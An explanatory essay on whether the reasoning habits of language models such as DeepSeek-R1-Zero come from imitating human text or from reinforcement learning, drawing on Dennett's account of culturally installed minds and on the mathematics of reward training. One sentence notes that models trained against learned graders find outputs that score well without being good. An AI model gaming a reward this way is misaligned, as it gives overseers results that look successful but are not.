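# Where AI Thought Patterns Come From: Imitation of Human Text or Reinforcement Learning

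## Dennett's culturally installed machine and how language models are trained

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers make one mostly in two steps. They first train a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Later they give it problems with checkable answers and reinforce whatever it wrote in the attempts that reached the right answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that went through only those two steps. It became very good at competition mathematics, but it also began mixing English and Chinese within a single solution. Nobody had asked for that, and the reward took no account of language, so it is not obvious where the habit came from.

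The patterns in a model's written reasoning have two obvious possible sources, the human text it was trained on and the reward. Whether that reasoning reports what the network actually computes is a separate question, not covered here. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) took up a similar question about people, asking how much of the way a person thinks comes with the brain and how much comes from other people. He concluded that a great deal comes from other people, and his terms fit language models surprisingly well.

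### A serial machine in a parallel brain

People experience much of their thinking as a single sequence of words and images. The brain seems unlikely to produce such a sequence, because billions of neurons work at the same time across many specialised regions, and no region brings everything together. In chapters 7 to 9 of the book, Dennett proposes that a virtual machine produces it.

A virtual machine is a pattern of operation defined by rules rather than physical parts, and it runs on hardware built differently. For example, a word processor makes a laptop behave like a typewriter. In *Chapter 10 "INTUITION PUMPS"* (Brockman, 1996), Dennett applies the idea to people, saying that "what we have in our heads is software". *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (Dennett, 2018) gives an example from TeX, Donald Knuth's typesetting program. TeX puts stretchable "glue" between each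 pair of words and stretches it until the line fits the margins. This glue is a data structure that does the one job glue would do there, without the properties Knuth didn't need, such as smell and shine.

The same article gives a small example of how one person can set up such a machine in another. A psychologist tells a volunteer to press one button on hearing a tone and a different button on hearing a click. For the next half hour, the volunteer's brain, which could do almost anything, carries out this task. Dennett calls the result a transient virtual machine, and a couple of spoken sentences are enough to install it.

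Dennett models the machine that runs in the brain all day on the von Neumann computer, the ordinary kind, which fetches one instruction, carries it out and fetches the next. He enjoys the irony of this comparison, because the design goes back to Alan Turing, who arrived at it by thinking about how a person works through a calculation step by step on paper. Engineers then built fast serial hardware to do what human minds do slowly and with effort. The brain, by contrast, has parallel hardware and runs something roughly serial on it, inefficiently, because the brain did not evolve for this purpose.

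Dennett calls the result a "Joycean" machine, after James Joyce, whose novels follow a character's thoughts as they wander from a smell to a memory to a half-finished sentence. The name helps correct the comparison to a von Neumann computer, because the stream of thought drifts, repeats itself and gets distracted instead of following a program exactly, as such a computer does.

Dennett also argues that no one inside the mind writes the stream of consciousness. In Chapter 8, he rejects the idea that a central decision-maker first chooses what to mean and then passes it to a separate language system to put into words. He prefers Pandemonium, a scheme from early artificial intelligence in which many small processes compete for a task and one wins. In the version that Brockman printed, many scraps of language compete to be spoken, most of them unsuitable, and "Your feet are too big!" wins. The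 speaker hears the sentence, does not correct it, and concludes that it was meant.

How the brain runs this virtual machine remains unknown. Dennett conceded in 2018 that neurons, which are unsynchronised and all slightly different, cannot implement one the way a chip does. He called the idea a promising hunch supported by an existence proof from computing.

### Genes, learning and other people

Dennett names three processes that could have designed the machine. The slowest is genetic evolution, which built the brain and gave it considerable plasticity, the capacity to change with use. The second is learning within a single life, in which a plastic brain tries things, keeps what works and lets the rest fade. Dennett regards this as a kind of natural selection within a single brain, and he later ranked such processes in what he called the tower of generate-and-test. The third is culture, which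 lets one person benefit from what others have found out.

Dennett borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's word "meme" for a unit of culture, such as a word, method, habit or tune, that spreads when one mind copies it from another. The philosopher Richard Rorty, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books in 1991, thought this idea might turn out to be its most fertile part, and quoted Dennett's three reasons for crediting culture with the stream of consciousness. The stream of consciousness is too recent to be part of the brain's inborn wiring, it spreads to young brains through early training, and it takes hold through countless tiny adjustments in a plastic brain, so an anatomist looking at the tissue would probably not see it.

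Rorty also likened the child's brain, as culture reshapes it, to a "connectionist" computer, now called a neural network. Nobody writes out the steps for such a machine. Its trainers let it "blunder around for a while" and tell it when it has done something they approve of. Rorty used this as a metaphor for child-rearing in 1991, but it also describes reasonably well how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero.

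"Culturally installed" means acquired from other minds through language, imitation or teaching. This excludes reflexes present at birth and tricks that someone works out entirely alone. The second exclusion is hard to apply to a language model that practises on its own attempts.

In chapter 7, Dennett tells a story about how the habit of inner speech began. In the story, early hominids have a simple language, which they use partly to ask one another for help. When one asks, another hears the request and, more or less automatically, says something useful. Then one day a hominid asks for help when nobody is near. Hearing its own request prompts the same helpful reply that a neighbour's request would have, and the hominid finds that it has answered itself.

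In the story, the speaker's brain already held the answer, but the part that had the information was poorly connected to the part that needed it. Speaking aloud connected them through the mouth and ears. A creature that picked up this habit could then speak more quietly and eventually silently, which is faster and keeps its plans private.

Dennett offers this as a reconstruction, without fossil evidence. In an online review, *book review consciousness explained*, a reader who admires the book judges the self-questioning story probably false. But the larger claim depends on people learning from others how to talk themselves through a problem, not on the story about the ancestor, and the evidence for that learning is better. Frankish (2021), in *Technology and the Human Minds*, points to research on child development in the tradition of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Adults talk a child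 through a task the child could not manage alone. The child then says similar things to itself, first aloud and later silently.

Frankish, a philosopher who builds on Dennett's account, also explains what talking to oneself does, using the example of long division. A pupil writes the numbers in the layout taught at school, and each step raises a small question, such as seven minus two, whose answer simply comes to mind. Fast, automatic processes supply all of these answers. The taught procedure only breaks a problem those processes cannot solve into pieces they can. Frankish and Dennett call this autostimulation, in which a person produces words or marks and then perceives them, which gives the automatic processes something new to work on.

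Frankish argues that talking to itself can help the brain even though it gains no new facts. Subsystems without a direct link can share information this way, as in the ancestor story, and learned procedures keep the talk directed at the problem. He adds that memory holds far more than any one question needs. When a person puts a question into words, many stored items compete to be the answer, and the winner makes related items more likely to win the next round. A person can get a long way into a problem by such steps, although many paths lead nowhere.

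Stephen Clark objected that memes, unlike genes, have no identifiable location and no distinction between the inherited instructions and the organism they build. In *Living on the Edge*, Dennett (1993) accepted these differences but did not consider them defects, and said that one could probably draw the missing distinction if it proved useful. The philosopher Ned Block made a more damaging objection in *What Is Dennett’s Theory a Theory of?*, this time to Dennett's claim that human consciousness is a huge complex of memes. Block replied that children do not learn from their culture to see, hear or feel pain, and that they must see and hear before they can pick up any culture. He added that culture can also change feet, as a lifetime in high heels does, without making feet a cultural construction.

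Block seems right about seeing and hearing, but his argument is much weaker against the narrower claim about reasoning that Frankish defends. Frankish's claim is that step-by-step thinking in words is a set of habits that people acquire from other people and run on a brain that evolved for other work. We need only this part of Dennett's account for the question about language models, and we can state it without deciding whether any model is conscious.

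### What each stage of training imitates or rewards

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the network does many calculations in parallel and ends with a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in. So when a model writes out its working, each line becomes part of the input for the next. The text it writes before its final answer is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Mechanically, this is the same loop as the pupil's long division. Where the model got the habit of writing such lines depends on its training, which comes in stages.

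**Pretraining** comes first and uses by far the most text. The network is given a passage and assigns probabilities to the next token. The training program then calculates a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The program adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce the average loss. At this stage the model learns to imitate all the text it is trained on, including textbooks, proofs, and forum threads in which somebody works through a calculation, notices a mistake and starts again. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English.

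Pretraining produces a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. Given a mathematics question, it may write a solution or more questions, because exam papers list one question after another.

**Midtraining**, where developers use it, keeps the same next-token objective but trains on selected text. This text contains a lot of mathematics, code and worked solutions, and often includes reasoning traces, some of them generated by earlier models. The model learns to imitate the kind of writing its developers want more of. This stage makes the term "base model" ambiguous, because two models can both be called that when only one has trained at length on worked solutions, and a developer may not say whether its model has.

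**Supervised fine-tuning** narrows the imitation further. Developers collect prompts paired with chosen responses, written by people or by another model, and train the model to give those responses. Guo and colleagues worried that people tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts when they write out a solution. A model that imitates these clean solutions learns to write them, which is a different skill from finding them. For that reason, they left this stage out of R1-Zero's training.

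**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** (RLVR) trains a model without giving it a target text to imitate. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, and a program checks the final answers by comparing a number with the known result or by running code against test cases. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. The program scores only the final answer, so it doesn't matter whether the reasoning is well written or mixes languages.

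An older form of reinforcement learning uses a second neural network, trained on human preferences, to grade the model's responses. Guo and colleagues did not use such graders to train R1-Zero's reasoning, because over a long training run a model tends to find outputs that score well without being any good. A fixed rule that checks whether the answer is 42 is much harder to exploit.

### How a right answer changes the model

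"Made more likely" has an exact meaning. DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which samples a group of attempts at the same problem and judges each against the rest. If the group has G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

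If two of eight attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the two correct attempts and lowers that of the other six, in proportion to those numbers.

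Training reinforces a correct attempt more strongly when success is rare. If one attempt in sixteen is correct, its advantage is about +3.87. If all the attempts succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The method therefore works on problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

The number also applies to the whole attempt, so if a correct solution includes a pointless detour or a phrase in another language, that part gets the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem. Over many problems, the positive and negative numbers given to useless parts should tend to cancel out, because those parts also appear in failed attempts, but the formula doesn't identify or remove them.

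The algorithm also restrains changes to the model in two ways. It caps how much credit a single update can get for changing the probability of an attempt, and it applies a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. At first, this penalty pulls the model toward human writing. But Guo and colleagues replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without keeping the model near a fixed point.

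Because reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional success to work on, researchers want to know what a model can do in many tries as well as in one. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With p = 0.01, the model will almost always fail on a single try, but with k = 256 the formula gives a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 0.92, chance of at least one success. Using that success still requires someone who can recognise a right answer. In a group of sixteen tries, the chance of at least one success is about 0.15, so roughly one group in seven would give the algorithm a correct answer to reinforce.

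Much of the argument about what reinforcement learning does depends on this arithmetic. A rise in pass@1 from 1% to 80% might mean that the model has acquired an ability or, equally, that it now does reliably what it used to do once in a hundred tries. Comparing pass@k before and after training at large k is one way to tell.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so applying it to a benchmark average can mislead. Suppose a model has p = 0.02 on half the problems in a test and p = 0 on the rest. Its average pass@1 is again 0.01, but its pass@256 is about 0.50, because it never solves the second half, however many times it tries.

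### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Nearly everyone in this debate cites R1-Zero because its training recipe is so simple. Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token. They skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained the model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic problems. The only two rewards, weighted equally, were for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.

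Each training step used 32 problems with 16 attempts each, or 512 attempts. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

The main result is from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number. During training, the share of problems the model solved on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the team sampled several answers to each problem and took the most common one, the model solved 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average human competitor's. Such scores are common by late 2026, but this model's developers had not shown it any chosen examples of how to reason at length.

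The model's traces grew longer as its scores rose, from hundreds of tokens early in training to thousands later. Length was not part of the reward, so the traces grew because longer ones more often ended in a correct answer. The developers did limit the length, and when they doubled the maximum from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200, both accuracy and trace length jumped. Longer traces left room for checking results and trying other approaches. At one stage the word "wait" suddenly became common, in what the team called an "aha moment" and other researchers have since disputed.

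The same model's traces were hard to read, and it scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well a model answers everyday requests. The finished product, DeepSeek-R1, scored 87.6.

R1, the finished product, went through a longer and more typical training process. The team first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The first checkpoint scored only 59.0% on the mathematics examination, well below R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%. According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the developers followed this with another round of imitation, in which they had the model generate candidate answers, kept the best, and mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 training samples. After a last round of reinforcement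 learning, R1 scored 79.8%. Unlike in R1-Zero, where the two are separate, imitation and reward alternate so often in a model like R1 that it is hard to tell which of them produced a given habit.

People still shaped how R1-Zero learned to reason. Guo and colleagues' claim that it explored reasoning "independent of human priors" is too strong even on their own description of the set-up. They wrapped every problem in a template of a few English sentences, which describes an assistant that "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then gives the user an answer. People wrote that template, chose the problems, worked out the reference answers, and decided that one correct number at the end was what counted. They supplied no model solutions to copy, so the network had to find its reasoning among the things that training on 14.8 trillion tokens had already made it likely to write.

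## Two accounts: reinforcement learning selects human patterns, or it grows new ones

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from training runs like R1-Zero's. Some hold that the reward selects ways of reasoning that people had already written down and makes them common. If so, a reasoning model's thought patterns come almost entirely from human culture. Others hold that human text only gets a model started, and that trial and error then produces ways of reasoning that no one ever wrote down. In that case, the model may stop using the human patterns it started with.

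### Language models as a cultural technology

The selection account begins with the view that a language model is a technology for using information that other people have gathered. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all serve this purpose, and object to treating the models as agents. A market price, for example, condenses many facts about who needs what, and who can make it, into one number that buyers can act on without knowing those facts. Farrell and colleagues think a language model does something similar for written culture. It loses detail, as a price does, but it can also rearrange the material in ways that a library catalogue can't. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier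 job applicants.

Shalizi (2025), one of the four, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from one mind to another. It does so only through something outside both minds, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. Shalizi concludes that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

For reasoning, "retrieval" has to mean retrieving methods, because a model that solves a new competition problem can't be looking up the answer. It may be using moves, such as trying a small case or substituting a variable, that appeared thousands of times in the human solutions it was trained on. People learn mathematics in much the same way. Farrell and colleagues add that imitation is only useful if somebody innovates, and they credit that innovation to people, who can test their ideas against the world and revise them. They see no reason in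 principle why a machine couldn't do this too, but they judged in 2025 that AI systems were far from it and that making large models larger would not help.

Training by reward is the obvious difficulty for this view. Farrell and colleagues discuss the kind in which people rate a model's outputs, which is easy to count as further human input because tens of thousands of people do the rating. They also note that even models that write out a chain of thought regularly start from a conversation with a human user. Farrell and Shalizi restated the view in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, describing language models as compressed summaries of their training text, "post-processed" to do more complex tasks. None of these remarks settles the case of R1-Zero, whose reward came from a program that compared answers. To extend the selection account to such a model,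 its defenders need a reason to think that a right-or-wrong signal cannot put new patterns into the model, and there is a mathematical one.

### The reward as a filter

The argument concerns reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference copy, here the base model. Write π_base(y) for the probability that the base model produces a particular trace y, π(y) for the trained model's probability of producing it, and R(y) for the reward. Training then tries to maximise

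$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

The left-hand term is the average reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_base(y)) over traces generated by the trained model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to traces, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. β sets how large the penalty is for diverging from the base model.

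This problem has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short derivation, which differentiates the objective with respect to the probability of each trace, on the condition that all the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives log π(y) = log π_base(y) + R(y)/β + a constant, and therefore

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

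where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To get the ideal trained model, one multiplies each trace's old probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, and then rescales.

Suppose that 2% of the traces a base model writes for some problem are correct, that a correct trace has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and that β is 0.2. The factor for a correct trace is exp(5), or about 148.4, and for a wrong one it is exp(0), or 1. The correct traces have a combined weight of 0.02 × 148.4 = 2.97, against 0.98 for the wrong ones. Dividing by the total of 3.95 gives the correct traces a share of about 75%, up from 2%. The result depends heavily on β, since the correct share reaches only about 5% with β = 1 but 99.8% with β = 0.1.

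Now suppose the correct traces are of two kinds, 1.5% that use algebra and 0.5% that work through cases. Both kinds get the same factor, so they end at about 56% and 19%, which is still three to one. The reward makes correct traces more common without changing the proportion of them that have any given feature. If one correct trace in twenty switches into Chinese halfway, one in twenty will still do so afterwards. A trace with probability zero stays at zero, because 148 times zero is zero.

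*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) shows that as β shrinks, the formula approaches a filter that removes every wrong answer and leaves the correct ones in their original proportions. Of all the models that always answer correctly, this filtered model is the closest to the base model.

This result still holds if developers replace the reference copy during training, as DeepSeek did. Applying the formula twice with β = 0.2, starting the second time from the trained model, gives exactly the same result as applying it once with β = 0.1, and each round preserves the old proportions. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) adds that a model learning from its own attempts stays close to its current behaviour at each update, whereas supervised fine-tuning may pull it toward text quite unlike its own.

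If the formula described training exactly, the reward would only select among patterns the model already had. It could still change the model's output greatly, just as an editor can transform a manuscript by cutting 98 of every 100 pages without writing anything new.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, make the best-known case that reinforcement learning grows new patterns. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities. But human text doesn't contain undiscovered theorems, and they think the supply of text good enough to improve a strong system is running out. They want systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, because this data gets better as the system does. They also want the reward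 to come from the world, such as an exam result or the measured strength of a material, because a human judge who rates ideas before they are tried will mark down good ones that the judge doesn't appreciate. Physics World reported that Silver has compared learning from human data to a student cramming for an exam, and learning from experience to a baby exploring a room.

Silver and Sutton argue that a system that doesn't test its ideas against the world becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". A system trained on human thought 5,000 years ago, they write, might have explained a physical event by spirits, one trained 1,000 years ago by God, and one trained 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these explanations by making hypotheses and testing them.

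Silver and Sutton apply the argument to reasoning traces as well. A language model that writes text for itself to read can in principle carry out any algorithm, but they think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for this. They expect a system that learns how to think from experience to find better ones. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

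The precedent for this is Go. AlphaGo first learned to predict strong players' moves from records of human games, then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, published in *Nature* a year later by Silver and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which was given the rules, began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. Silver and Sutton point out that AlphaZero, a later program of the same family, found strategies that changed how people play both chess and Go.

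AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that human players had worked out over centuries, and later came to prefer some of its own. This complicates the selection account, since a program can arrive at a human pattern because it works, without inheriting it. A reasoning model that checks its sums as a careful student would might have learned the habit from human text, or might have developed it during reinforcement learning because checking led to more correct answers.

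Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's results as an early sign of the change they want. But in an April 2026 interview with WIRED, Silver called large language models fundamentally limited by their dependence on human data, according to rustj's summary in *The Shape of the Ask*. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, uses no pretraining and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital. One can therefore believe that reinforcement learning grows new ways of thinking and still doubt that it does so in a model that started from human text. The growth account of R1-Zero needs a further argument to explain how a reward can produce something new from familiar pieces.

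### How small improvements add up

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes that argument. Many hard problems take several steps, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.3, and the steps are independent, it gets all five steps of a problem right with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. Someone who samples 128 attempts will probably see no success and may conclude that the model can't solve the problem. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the probability of getting all five right rises to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. The paper calls reinforcement learning an "amplifier at the micro-level" that looks like a creator at the macro-level.

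The effect is larger in longer chains. A ten-step chain with a 0.3 chance of success at each step succeeds about 6 times in a million. With sixteen attempts to a group, only about one group in ten thousand would contain a success, so training on the ten-step problem itself would have almost nothing to reinforce. If the chance at each step rises to 0.95, the same chain succeeds about 60% of the time, a hundred thousand times as often.

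The improvement in the steps has to come from shorter problems. On a problem that needs only one of the steps, 30% of attempts succeed. On a problem that needs two, 9% succeed, and a group of sixteen attempts contains at least one success 78% of the time. With β at about 0.26, the reweighting formula raises the success rate on a single step from 30% to 95%. Applied to the whole ten-step trace with the same β, it raises the probability only from 0.0006% to about 0.03%.

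So both accounts can be right about the same model. At each step, the reward selected something by reinforcing what the model already did three times in ten. But the model used to produce the full ten-step procedure only about six times in a million and now produces it more often than not, so it seems unreasonable to deny that the procedure is new. The difference between selecting and creating is one of degree here, and it depends on whether one is describing steps or whole solutions.

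The distinction between selecting and creating patterns is uninformative when the unit is very small or very large. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that a language model ordinarily gives every possible token, and therefore every finite text, some probability above zero. At the level of tokens, training can therefore only select, even if it produced proofs in a language nobody had seen. At the level of complete solutions, nearly every success on a new problem is a creation, including a schoolchild's. For a question about culture, the useful units are methods and habits of intermediate size, such as checking a result, splitting a problem into cases or returning to an earlier line of reasoning. Dennett's memes are units of roughly this size.

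The multiplication also treats the steps as independent, which they are not. A model may notice at step six that step four was wrong and fix it, which makes long chains easier than the calculation implies, or it may misread the question at the start and make every later step useless. The multiplication also leaves out the skill of choosing which step comes next. If the model almost never picks the right order, practice on single steps won't teach it to. A defender of selection can say that the model learned the order from human text, but only experiments can show whether it did.

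### Where real training departs from the formula

The reweighting formula describes the best possible end state. Training samples traces and adjusts the model in small steps, so it may never reach that state, and for rare solutions the formula greatly overestimates what training can achieve. Suppose a problem's only correct trace has a probability of one in a trillion. With β = 0.02, the factor is exp(50), about 5 × 10²¹, and the ideal trained model would write that trace nearly every time. No real run would get there, because the model has to write the trace before training can reinforce it, and R1-Zero wrote only about 5.3 million attempts in its whole training. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model that keeps sampling its most likely wrong answers gets no signal that would lead it to an unlikely right one.

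Researchers who test models face the same limit. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of success is below about 0.00037. The ten-step procedure's chance of six in a million is far below that, so researchers can't tell from sampling alone whether a model is unable to produce it or would just do so very rarely.

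Kruszewski and colleagues note that some developers also set β to zero, which removes the penalty. Any model that always answers correctly then earns the full reward, whatever mixture of correct traces it writes. The objective no longer favours the old proportions, so the mixture depends on the course of training. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show in *Wrong the Same Way* that simple reward training favours whichever correct answer the model already writes most often. Training reinforces that answer more often, so its lead grows. The three-to-one split between algebra and cases could become almost all algebra.

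Li and colleagues found another departure from pure filtering, which comes from using one set of weights for every problem. They took a network small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer, and trained it on 64 multiplication problems with a faulty checker that accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer for each problem. If training were a pure filter, the wrong answers would keep their initial share of the rewarded responses, about 13%. When each wrong answer earned a reward on only one problem, the share fell to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer earned a reward on all 64, the share ended at 16% on average, though it varied a lot between runs, and a larger learning rate pushed it much higher. Rewarding an answer on one problem also makes it more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. When the team gave each problem its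 own parameters, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer no longer mattered.

The network was tiny and the behaviour was a mistake, but the mechanism should apply to good habits as well. A habit such as checking, which helps on many kinds of problem, could gain more than the formula allows, while one that helps on only a few could disappear. A model might then have only human habits, but in a mixture that no human has.

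Sharing can also do harm. Nguyen and colleagues find that learning to solve some problems can make correct solutions to others less likely. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k could never fall, at any k, under the exact formula. The falls that several teams have measured are evidence that real training does more than filter, but they don't show that it grows new patterns.

### How far the comparison with Go goes

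AlphaGo Zero had several advantages that a language model lacks. A Go board has 361 points, and the rules determine which moves are legal. A language model chooses each token from its entire vocabulary, and the number of possible texts multiplies with every token (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*). Sequoia Capital puts the complexity of Go at about 10¹⁷⁰. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has that many possible texts at a length of 34 tokens, which is a sentence or two.

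A game of Go has a winner even when both players move at random, so AlphaGo Zero had wins and losses to learn from in its first hour. Random tokens almost never form a correct answer in mathematics, so a language model that started from scratch would have almost no successes to reinforce. Pretraining solves this problem. Go also has a single goal, whereas Nguyen and colleagues point out that in language-model training each problem is in effect a separate task with its own reward, so progress on one can damage another.

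Despite its name, R1-Zero was trained more like the original AlphaGo, which learned from records of human games before it practised, than like AlphaGo Zero. R1-Zero started with Chinese, English and a vast stock of worked solutions, whereas AlphaGo Zero started without human games and so had no human way of playing to keep or abandon.

Silver and Sutton concede that their game-playing systems never progressed from closed problems, which have a single exact reward, to open-ended ones. Mathematics with checkable answers falls between the two, because the reward is as exact as in Go but the model can write anything before its final answer.

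### What the two accounts disagree about

Once both sides accept the arithmetic, they still disagree about how often base models checked their work, backtracked or split up problems before reinforcement learning. The selection account requires that these habits were common enough to turn up during training and that they came from human text. The two sides also disagree about whether reinforcement learning can assemble a procedure that the base model would not have produced in any realistic number of attempts and, if it can, whether human text supplied all the parts and the order in which to use them.

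The accounts also lead to different predictions about language. If the reward only filters, mixed-language traces should become more common only to the extent that they already reached correct answers more often than other traces. If Silver and Sutton are right about human language, the wording of traces should move further from it as training continues. Developers now train many models on traces that earlier models wrote. If reward training invents habits, the later models should pick them up, and so learn some habits that did not come from human text.

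## A third account: trial and error is part of how culture installs a mind

On both the selection account and the growth account, whatever a model learned from the reward is something it did not learn from people. Dennett, by contrast, thought that trial and error ran through all human learning, including what people learn from one another. On that view, a model's practice under a reward could be part of how it learns from people. Dennett died in April 2024, some months before any company released a reasoning model to the public, so applying his view to such models is an extrapolation.

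### The tower of generate-and-test

Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, sorts creatures by how they come up with new behaviour and how they test it. He calls the scheme the Tower of Generate-and-Test and admits it is outrageously oversimplified. It has four kinds of creature, each keeping the abilities of those below it.

Darwinian creatures are at the bottom, and their designs come from natural selection. Genes vary blindly, and individuals with bad designs die or fail to breed. Beavers, which Dennett describes elsewhere in the essay, seem to build dams because of this kind of selection. They hate the sound of running water, and when a researcher played recordings of it through loudspeakers, the beavers covered them with mud.

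Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, can also change during their lives. They try one action after another, and inborn reinforcers make them repeat whatever works. An animal that presses a lever by accident, gets food and then presses it more often is learning this way. The method works well as long as no early mistake is fatal.

Popperian creatures try actions out in their heads first. Dennett borrows a phrase from the philosopher Karl Popper to say that this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". For example, someone might think of crossing a frozen pond, imagine the ice breaking, and take the path instead. To do this, a creature needs what Dennett calls an inner environment, something in the brain with enough information about the world to favour actions that would work there.

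Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, generate and test with tools that others designed. Gregory's example is a pair of scissors, whose user benefits from the good deal of thought that went into the design without having to repeat it. Words are the most important of these tools. Dennett puts science at the very top, because scientists make their mistakes in public so that others can help to correct them. He remarks that chimpanzees may be good natural psychologists, but they never get to compare their observations with one another.

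He also explains how language helps with the testing. To learn from a mistake, a creature has to work out which of its actions caused it, a problem that AI researchers call credit assignment. Someone who has put the steps into words can go back over them in any order and at any speed. R1-Zero's training algorithm handled credit assignment crudely, by giving every token in an attempt the same score. But a model that writes out its working can reread the steps and find the bad one before it answers.

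In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that the creatures form a tower. He adds "Humean" creatures, which learn that one event predicts another without any reward for doing so, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. In the survey of invertebrates he relies on, the animals that learn from reward are a subset of those that learn by association. He also argues that social learning is far too widespread among animals to belong on a floor above the Popperians, and treats it as a separate step that a Skinnerian creature can take.

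This correction matters for language models, which acquire these abilities in an order that no animal does. Pretraining is closest to Humean learning, since the network learns which token tends to follow which, without learning from the results of its own actions. But it learns to predict human sentences, so it picks up Gregorian tools at the same time. Skinnerian learning, from rewards, comes last. When a model substitutes a possible answer back into an equation, finds that it fails and drops it, it is doing something Popperian. Godfrey-Smith thinks that label requires a creature to assess the consequences of an option internally, not merely to have some filter on what it does. Checking an answer this way seems to meet that standard.

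### Selection inside the mind

The tower elaborates an argument from Dennett's 1975 essay *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978). The law of effect is the principle that animals repeat actions that have been rewarded. Behaviourists hoped to explain all learning with it but could not, because people often find the right action without ever having been rewarded for anything like it.

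Dennett's remedy is to keep the law and apply it inside the head. The outer environment selects among actions after a creature has performed them, while an inner environment makes possible actions more or less likely beforehand. He compares this to pain, which took over some of the selecting that only death had done before. The inner environment can also change with experience, so that a creature learns how to learn. In a footnote, he adds that somebody can tell him once what won't work on a problem, and he can learn the lesson immediately. Other people can therefore supply a learner with ideas and also change which ideas the learner rejects.

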